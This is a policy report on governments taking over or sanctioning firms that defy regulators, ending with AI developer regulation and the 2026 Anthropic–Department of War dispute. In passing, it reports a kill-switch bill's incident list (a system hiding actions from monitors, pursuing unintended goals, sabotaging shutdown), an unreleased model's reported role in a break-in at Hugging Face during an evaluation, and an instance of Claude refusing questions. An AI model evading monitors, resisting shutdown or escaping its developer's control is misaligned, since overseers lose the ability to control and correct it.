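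Afinia and Air-e took on halves of the same failed network, but the state took over only Air-e. Semana's *Afinia, un gran reto* (2026), an opinion piece that puts Afinia's case, says that Afinia has invested more than 3.6 trillion pesos, loses 29% of its power and collects about 85% of what it bills. Air-e loses 32% and collects 72%. This gap may have existed before the takeover, since the state presumably took over Air-e because it was already doing worse.

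### Two insurers that went back to their owners

Colombia's health regulator took over Sanitas, a large health insurer, in April 2024, citing its finances and patients' complaints. In 2025 the Constitutional Court set the takeover aside because the regulator had violated the company's right to due process. Unlike the owners of the Czech and Bulgarian banks, Sanitas's owners regained control while the company was still operating.

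Sanitas was in poor shape when state management ended. Arcila (2026) reports in *El totazo de la EPS Sanitas del español Joseba Grajales* that by July 2026 it was among the five insurers with the largest losses, and blames the year and a half of state management. Other insurers were also losing money, and the one with the largest losses had lost almost 12 trillion pesos, so at least part of the cause probably lay in how Colombia pays for health care.

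The regulator has since found new faults, and in November 2026 it ordered Sanitas to act immediately on late and incomplete medicine deliveries, which had worsened after the insurer changed its pharmacy operator (González 2026, *Supersalud impone medida cautelar a EPS Sanitas*). Because the regulator started with a specific order this time, a refusal would be much easier to prove than in 2024.

Another insurer, Coosalud, had about 3.4 million members and was one of seven still under state control when President Gustavo Petro's government ended in 2026, according to Infobae's *Golpe judicial a la intervención de Coosalud* (2026). In October an administrative tribunal ordered the regulator to return it to its owners. *Tribunal ordena la devolución inmediata de la EPS Coosalud* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that the judges criticised the takeover as ineffective. This criticism goes beyond the complaint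 in the Sanitas case because it concerns the takeover's results as well as its legality. If other courts follow, a regulator may have to show that its administrators are achieving something in order to keep them in place.

### Thames Water and a threat that has not been carried out

Ministers threatened to put Thames Water into special administration but shelved that option in summer 2026. The company has 16 million customers and about £20 billion of debt. The alternative was a £10 billion rescue offered by its main creditors. In June 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said the offer did not do enough for customers or the environment.

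In September the EFRA Committee urged ministers to reject the creditors and expected Thames to enter special administration when its money ran out at the end of the year. But lenders provided another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due*. Thames also asked its creditors to wait until March 2028 for about £12 billion. A court will consider that extension on 13 January 2027, according to Wraight (2026) in *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*.

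On 1 December Thames Water's creditors made what they called their final offer. Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) reports that they would put in £3.5 billion of equity and write off £6.4 billion, or about 40%, of the main class of debt. LBC reports that the earlier offer was a 30% write-off. The increase is worth about £1.6 billion. The creditors also raised a fund for fixing the company's problems from £858 million to £1.47 billion, and offered the government a "golden share" with a veto over major asset sales and foreign takeovers. The regulator, Ofwat, was still reviewing the plan.

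The creditors improved their terms while a takeover was possible. The threat probably contributed, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for new laws on public ownership of failing water firms may have worried them just as much. In return, they wanted the regulator to waive certain penalties for poor performance for a time. The takeover power is meant to make a company obey its regulator, but so far it has helped to open a negotiation over which penalties the company must pay.

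The creditors' £6.4 billion write-off shows that they fear losing more in a takeover, but not that Thames Water has obeyed any particular order sooner. Ministers have also made the threat of a takeover less believable each time a deadline has passed.

### What the wartime numbers show

The second National War Labor Board sent the president only 31 of its roughly 362,000 cases, though that total includes voluntary wage cases. If only one case in 20 was a real dispute, the Board handled about 18,100 disputes and sent the president one in every 584, which would still be a very low rate of open refusal.

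It is much less clear how many employers gave way because they feared seizure. Employers' representatives had agreed to the system, which also held down wages. Many firms depended on war contracts, which were reason enough to avoid a quarrel with the government, and some employers must have thought it wrong to defy the government in wartime. Any of these could have produced the same figures without the threat of seizure.

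The timing of refusals would be better evidence of deterrence, but the First World War ended too soon after the 1918 seizures to provide much. Montgomery Ward kept refusing orders after it got its Chicago business back in 1944, so the first seizure failed to deter it, though it had cost the company very little. A firm that has seen the government back down may fear the next seizure less.

Blackman's list of presidential seizures does not settle the question either. It can show what happened after the threat of seizure failed, but it would not include employers who gave way to the threat.

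### Orders against banks

Researchers know more about banks, because American regulators have issued enough formal enforcement orders to study statistically. An order may require a bank to stop a practice, raise capital or change how it controls risk. The bank's own managers carry it out, so the studies measure the effects of orders, not takeovers.

Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2013), in *Enforcement actions and bank behavior*, examined orders issued between 2000 and 2010. Orders aimed at a bank's basic soundness reduced its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. But the risk of insolvency rose, possibly because the orders came too late. The later published version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, found that the share of bad loans also fell, but that regulatory capital did not rise and the effects were weaker after the financial crisis. On this evidence,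 banks responded more by reducing risk than by raising new capital, which would have demanded more of their owners.

Banks also lost deposits after orders. *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2019) matched a hand-collected list of orders with quarterly bank data from 2000 to 2014. In the year after an order, deposits fell by 8.5%, with uninsured deposits falling by 14.5% and insured ones by 7.4%. At those rates, a bank with $850 million of insured deposits and $150 million of uninsured ones would lose about $63 million of insured deposits and $22 million of uninsured ones. Insured depositors had little reason to panic, so some of the fall may have come from banks shrinking on purpose.

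Simply comparing banks with and without orders can mislead, because regulators pick banks that are already in trouble. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes an order more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. The later version, *The real effects of banking supervision*, uses differences in supervisors' monitoring that plausibly had nothing to do with local conditions. Among banks that operated in a single local market, those under orders lent less, and the orders temporarily slowed the growth of personal income, reduced the number of businesses and raised unemployment in the county.

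Even a lesser sanction, such as an order that leaves the managers in place, can therefore hurt people who had no part in the offence. A takeover could do more damage or less. Depositors might withdraw more if they heard that the state had removed the board, or they might trust the bank more because the state was now running it. The 8.5% figure does not show which would happen.

The studies also count only part of what regulators do. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018), in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management*, point out that informal actions are much more common than the formal ones covered in earlier studies. Lists of formal orders omit banks that complied after an informal warning, and lists of takeovers omit firms that complied after a formal order.

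### The cases that leave no record

Suppose that 100 companies like Aldermere each receive an order that is expensive to carry out, in a country where the state can take over those that refuse. Ninety-five comply, and the state takes over the other five and gets the order carried out at two of them. The power's value depends on what the 95 would have done without it. Anyone who studied only the takeovers would find a success rate of 40% and might call the power a failure.

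| | If the threat matters a great deal | If it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that would comply without the power | 70 | 95 |
| Companies that comply with it | 95 | 95 |
| Takeovers | 5 | 5 |
| Takeovers that get the order carried out | 2 | 2 |
| Extra orders carried out because of the power | 27 | 2 |

An observer would see the same thing in both columns, because nobody can observe what the 95 companies would have decided in a country without the step-in power. The first row is a guess, and the last row depends entirely on it.

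The five companies are unlikely to be typical. They refused when the other 95 complied, perhaps because they were poorer, their owners were more stubborn, or the order would have cost them more. Comparing the two groups would therefore make state managers look worse than they are. The fair comparison is with how the same five companies would have done under their old boards, which nobody can observe. Ilva's debts and Air-e's power losses would probably have been bad under any manager.

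Ministers tend to avoid a takeover while any other solution seems possible, so by the time they act, a firm that once chose not to comply may have run out of money and be unable to. Delis and colleagues suspected a similar delay in bank orders. Earlier takeovers might succeed more often, but the state would also take over some firms that were about to comply.

A change in the law can provide a better test. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) studied a 1989 Act that made American bank regulators publish their orders. Afterwards, regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner. Researchers could study takeovers the same way, comparing how often firms defied final orders before and after a country adopted the power, with similar firms in countries that did not adopt it as a control group. This would require many refusals and regulators willing to record each one, including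 those that ended after a phone call.

Some failures can be attributed to the state without a comparison group because the state made the choices itself. Colombia appointed six administrators at Air-e in two years, and Italy extended Ilva's deadlines after 2013. A government can avoid such mistakes even if nobody knows how well takeovers work on average. It could write down the refused order on the first day, have someone other than the manager's employer check the work, and inspect the firm again a year after the owners return. The evidence on takeovers is clearest for nursing homes, largely because inspectors did something close to this.

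## What AI developers can be ordered to do, and what follows a refusal

Nursing-home inspectors could tell whether a temporary manager had fixed a home because the law gave them access. Few governments have a right to inspect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so a developer that turns an evaluator away often had no legal duty to admit one. Where a decision is binding, the last sanction is usually a fine or a ban on offering the service. None of the measures in the table would let a government run a developer that disobeyed.

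| Status | Measure | Binding decision a developer could refuse | Who decides | Last sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | A demand for access to a model, or to restrict or recall it | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Law | China's generative AI rules | A security assessment before public release | Chinese regulators | Suspension of the service |
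| Law | California, New York and Illinois | Few, since developers mostly follow safety plans they write themselves | A court, if the state sues | Civil penalties |
| Voluntary | White House accord | None | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Bill | AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency order to restrict or shut down a system | Secretary of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day, and a lawsuit |
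| Bill | FRONTIER Act | An emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Secretary of Commerce | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Bill | MONITOR Act | Refusal of a licence to release a model | Commerce Department | No lawful release |
| Draft | SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards and a block on release | Commerce Department | Civil penalties |
| Draft | Anthropic's proposal | An order halting a model | A federal judge | Contempt of court |
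| Bill | AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | A federal evaluation before release | Energy Department | Daily fines and no lawful release |

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest binding demand for an external evaluation. It applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained do not settle whether the provider is obeying the Act. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks of serious harm across the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Each demand for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for not complying.

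Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can hold talks first, and if the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that later broke those commitments would be defying a decision whose terms it had proposed.

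The Act calls these demands "requests", but Article 101 allows a fine for deliberately or negligently failing to comply with them. The provider sees the Commission's preliminary findings and can answer them before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is the same for withholding a test account as for ignoring a recall. The articles do not let the Commission carry out a recall itself. The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and no developer appears to have tested them by refusing.

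The EU also has a Code of Practice for the same models, under which developers set risk thresholds and report serious incidents within days. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they meet the Act's binding duties. A company can therefore decline to sign without refusing a binding decision.

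In China, a provider whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that the assessment mainly covers content and security, including whether answers uphold "core socialist values", rather than catastrophic risk. The same rules let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a breach. A company that refuses the assessment cannot lawfully sell its product, which puts more pressure on it than a fine would. However, the assessment rule gives the state no power over a model that the company keeps for itself.

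### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour limit for reports.

Each company writes its own plan, so neither state decides beforehand whether a model is safe enough. A developer that broke its plan would break the law, but no outside body would order it to do anything until a court ruled. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

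The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares a federal draft with state laws. Shortly before that draft, Illinois passed its own frontier model bill, SB 315, which appears to add outside audits. A developer could then refuse to follow an auditor's opinion, but that opinion binds the company only if the law also requires the company to act on it. Neither the California nor the New York law allows a state takeover, and the Illinois law does not appear to either.

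DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a federal draft released in June could override the three states' frontier laws, but later versions of the main bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The White House accord and its 31 December deadline

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up a board committee to oversee it all. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called these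 standards "morally binding".

The accord does not let the auditor order the company to do anything. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is to make sure that the company fixes any problems. A company could therefore ignore a damning audit and break its promise without defying a binding decision. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which implies that the steps were not yet law.

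The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump created in October, has since put dates on some of the promises. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, report that the Force "set" a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors. The White House said the companies had agreed to that deadline at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

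Neither account cites a statute or regulation behind the deadline. A signatory that has not hired an auditor by New Year will have broken a promise to the president, but the accord does not make that illegal. It would be in a similar position to the steel companies that rejected non-binding recommendations in 1952. All six signatories sent representatives to the December meeting, and none appears to have refused to hire an auditor.

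A company that lied about its auditor would be in more danger than one that openly declined to hire an auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the Force, can act against businesses that deceive the public. But a company could avoid such action by admitting that it had changed its mind about hiring an auditor.

Developers can come under pressure to join voluntary arrangements. In June the president also ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already feel they need permission. The government can also press them in other ways, as it did with its 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. A developer may therefore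 have good reason to accept an evaluation that no law requires, but it would have no order to challenge in court.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

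Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company itself would have to carry out the order, preserve the model weights (the numbers the model learned in training), warn users and confirm to the government that it had complied.

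A company that receives a shutdown order from the Secretary has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days of the request, it counts as denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The process is much faster than in the bank or water cases, and the company gets no hearing before it must act.

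A company that defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations of the Act would cost up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief".

Turning away an evaluator would not activate any of this, because the bill does not require external evaluation and the emergency power applies only after an incident. The listed incidents include a system hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. All of them must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

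That exclusion makes sense, because a company that could be shut down over a model's bad behaviour in a test would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. But it may also leave out the sort of event that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began during an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a controlled test. It would have more trouble with the requirement that the developer offer the system to others.

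One of the listed incidents, "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system, could cover a company that defies an order, because the bill does not say who must do the interfering. Another item refers specifically to concealment by the technology, so a court might conclude that Congress meant the shutdown item to cover people too. If a developer obstructed a judge's order to take a model off the market, the Secretary might be able to issue an emergency order as well. Refusing an evaluation would still fall outside the definition, because an order to undergo an evaluation is not an instruction to shut down.

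The bill is less well drafted on checking compliance. The Secretary must verify compliance by audit, remote data or on-site inspection "upon a confirmation" from the company that it has carried out the order. If the company never confirmed this, the duty would not arise, although the Secretary could still investigate and subpoena documents and testimony. The bill also does not expressly require the company to let inspectors in.

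It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A developer whose off-switch failed during an emergency might owe nothing if the repair took four weeks. Without this clause, the maximum penalty for a 30-day violation would be $600 million. The clause sensibly protects a company that tried to comply and could not, but it gives that company less reason to check beforehand whether the switch works.

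### How much the fines would hurt

The penalties in these laws sound large, but frontier developers have very large revenues. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That figure is unaudited, and multiplying a recent period's sales up to a year can mislead when sales change quickly, but it gives a sense of scale:

- 3% of a year's turnover is 0.03 × 365, or about 11 days' revenue.
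- $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day, so a $20 million daily penalty takes about 11% of revenue.
- At the same rate, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes' revenue.

The EU's maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so if a company's sales had doubled since then, the fine would equal about five and a half days of its current revenue. On a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion. The Kill Switch Act's top penalty would take 97 or 98 days to reach that amount.

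Under the deterrence formula, these sums matter only relative to the cost of obeying. Disabling a feature that brings in 5% of the company's revenue would cost it about $9 million a day, so a $20 million penalty would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. Shutting down a model that brings in 60% would cost about $107 million a day. Even if half of that revenue went on running the model, obeying would cost more than twice as much as the penalty. The Kill Switch Act's fine is therefore a stronger deterrent against refusing minor restrictions than against refusing a full shutdown.

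The EU fine has a similar weakness. If withdrawing a model would cut a company's revenue by a third, the company would lose as much in 33 days of compliance as in the largest single fine. The Commission could presumably open a new case if the company still refused, but each case would take time.

Allowing an evaluation costs a company much less than withdrawing a model. The company needs staff to help the evaluators, and it may have to delay a release. In an honest dispute about access, a fine of 3% of turnover should usually be enough to make it comply. But a developer that expects the evaluation to find something serious might prefer to pay the fine, because letting the evaluators in could lead to a recall. This is why American bank law makes withholding records a ground for takeover by itself. None of the AI laws has an equivalent.

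The arithmetic leaves out other ways open defiance could hurt the company. Large customers might leave a supplier that was breaking federal law, government contracts might end, and employees might resign. These losses could easily matter more than the fine to a software company that relies on its customers' trust. But the company could also persuade customers that it was standing up to an unreasonable regulator.

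### What happens if the evaluators are locked out

The other leading American proposals differ most in what would happen if a developer refused to let anyone test its model. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, compare three of these proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that refused an evaluation would not have permission to release, and the government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. This is the simplest answer to a refusal, because delay hurts the developer instead of the regulator. But a release licence might not stop a company from internally using a model it never releases, such as the one involved at Hugging Face.

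Under the draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations instead. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Senator Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal.

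Evaluators inside a company would learn quickly if it stopped cooperating, which an outside auditor might not. They would also know the company's systems before any emergency. But their job would be to test, and under the published descriptions they could not run anything. Hashim and colleagues also object that most of the SAFE AI draft would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

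The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

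Refusing an assessment would not by itself amount to an imminent catastrophe. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early instead of acting "only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such powers, a regulator whose assessment was refused would have few options between a complaint and an emergency order. The Australian agency had a similar problem, since its only real sanction was to take a television station off the air.

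Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and the revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

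Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make it hardest for the government to act. Outside evaluators would review developers and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could seek to stop a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

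Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws.

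Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from a minister with a grudge, and England has the same requirement for removing a water company's managers. Hashim thinks fear of an erratic government explains much of the draft. The problem is that the department would have to prove a specific danger, and a developer that had kept evaluators away from its model would also have kept them from the evidence. Congress could fix this without removing the judge, for example by letting the court treat an unexplained refusal as evidence of risk or order the test itself.

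Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require AI developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is a policy outline, so it does not yet specify what would happen to a developer that refused.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would still require the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement yet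 on which ideas a final bill would include.

### Does any bill mention nationalisation?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing them. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Of the measures in this section, the bill most directly penalises refusing an evaluation, but it would not authorise the state to take control of the developer.

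Under the bill as introduced, the department would develop options for preventing or managing the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and nationalisation is named as one possibility. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, therefore overstates the bill when it claims that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought certain disasters likely enough.

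The mention of public ownership is still significant, because officials would have to study it as a possible response. But the bill connects it to how powerful AI might become, not to a company's disobedience. A developer could face a nationalisation proposal even after cooperating with every test, and the penalty for refusing them all would be only the fine and the ban on release.

### What a court could do

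A court might be able to have someone else carry out an act that a developer refuses to perform, which none of these measures lets a regulator do. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a judgment requires a party to perform a specific act and the party does not, the judge can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The act then counts as the party's own. This power, called substituted performance, is not limited to any industry.

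The Kill Switch Act would let the government sue for "appropriate relief", so a judge could order a developer to cut off access to a model and, if it refused, appoint someone else to do so. An order under Anthropic's draft might work the same way, although an order not to release a model is harder to fit into a rule about performing acts. Under either, a judge would probably try contempt before appointing someone. Judges can base daily contempt fines on what it takes to make a party comply, so the fines could exceed the $20 million that might not persuade a company facing a full shutdown to comply. Judges can also jail people who defy their orders.

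Both routes need a judgment against the company, and a judge cannot enforce an evaluation that no law or contract required. In the United States, the government would normally have had no case against a developer that turned away a voluntary evaluator in December 2026.

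## The two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the U.S. government had no law written for imposing its demands on AI developers, so it twice used other powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to make the company drop its limits on military use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two newer models.

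### What the Department of War wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the first dispute, most of which are uncontested. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

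In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it must permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then ordered officials to put a similar requirement into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained why in emails to the department. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department.

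Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's formal reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's red lines, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. In a later court declaration, he traced the second claim to a December 2025 meeting where he said Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

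*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a simpler argument that Michael made on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" This is more convincing than the fear of sabotage, since no commander would want to call a supplier during a battle. But it is a reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to make easier.

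### The ultimatum

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

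The department never tried the second option, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The Act lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a firm's other work, but Anthropic was already supplying Claude. The dispute was over the terms, so the government would have had to argue that it could demand a version of the product the company did not sell. Mentioning the Act also weakened the department's position later, when Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

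On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

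On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's announcement went much further than a refusal to buy. It was as if the Army had a dispute with an American company like Aldermere over the water for one base, and then forbade every builder and caterer that worked for the Army to use the company's water in its own offices. Lin found that section 3252 does not allow this, because it covers only certain technology used in national security systems.

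More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin suspended them on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, so they were not in full effect long enough to test whether they would make the company give way.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had challenged the two designations on 9 March, one in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

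Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she called the evidence of that risk "slim". The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model after the department had installed it. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. She also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

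The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think malice was necessary. The department needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal on one occasion to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

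Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and had given it little weight. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The courts also disagreed about whether it mattered that Anthropic never got a hearing. FASCSA requires certain procedures before an exclusion, and the department did not follow them. The majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered because Michael's memo rested on a mistake about how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

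Each view depends on what the judges thought the risk was. If they were worried that Anthropic might switch Claude off remotely, an engineer could have resolved that concern in an afternoon. If the risk was instead that Anthropic's training made Claude likely to refuse some orders, the company could hardly have denied it. Even then, a hearing could have considered milder measures, such as keeping Claude out of weapons systems and using it elsewhere. The department's records do not describe which alternatives it considered.

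In December 2026 Lin's permanent injunction blocked the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remained in force, so the department could still exclude Claude from its contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in Lin's court after the injunction. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request because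 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

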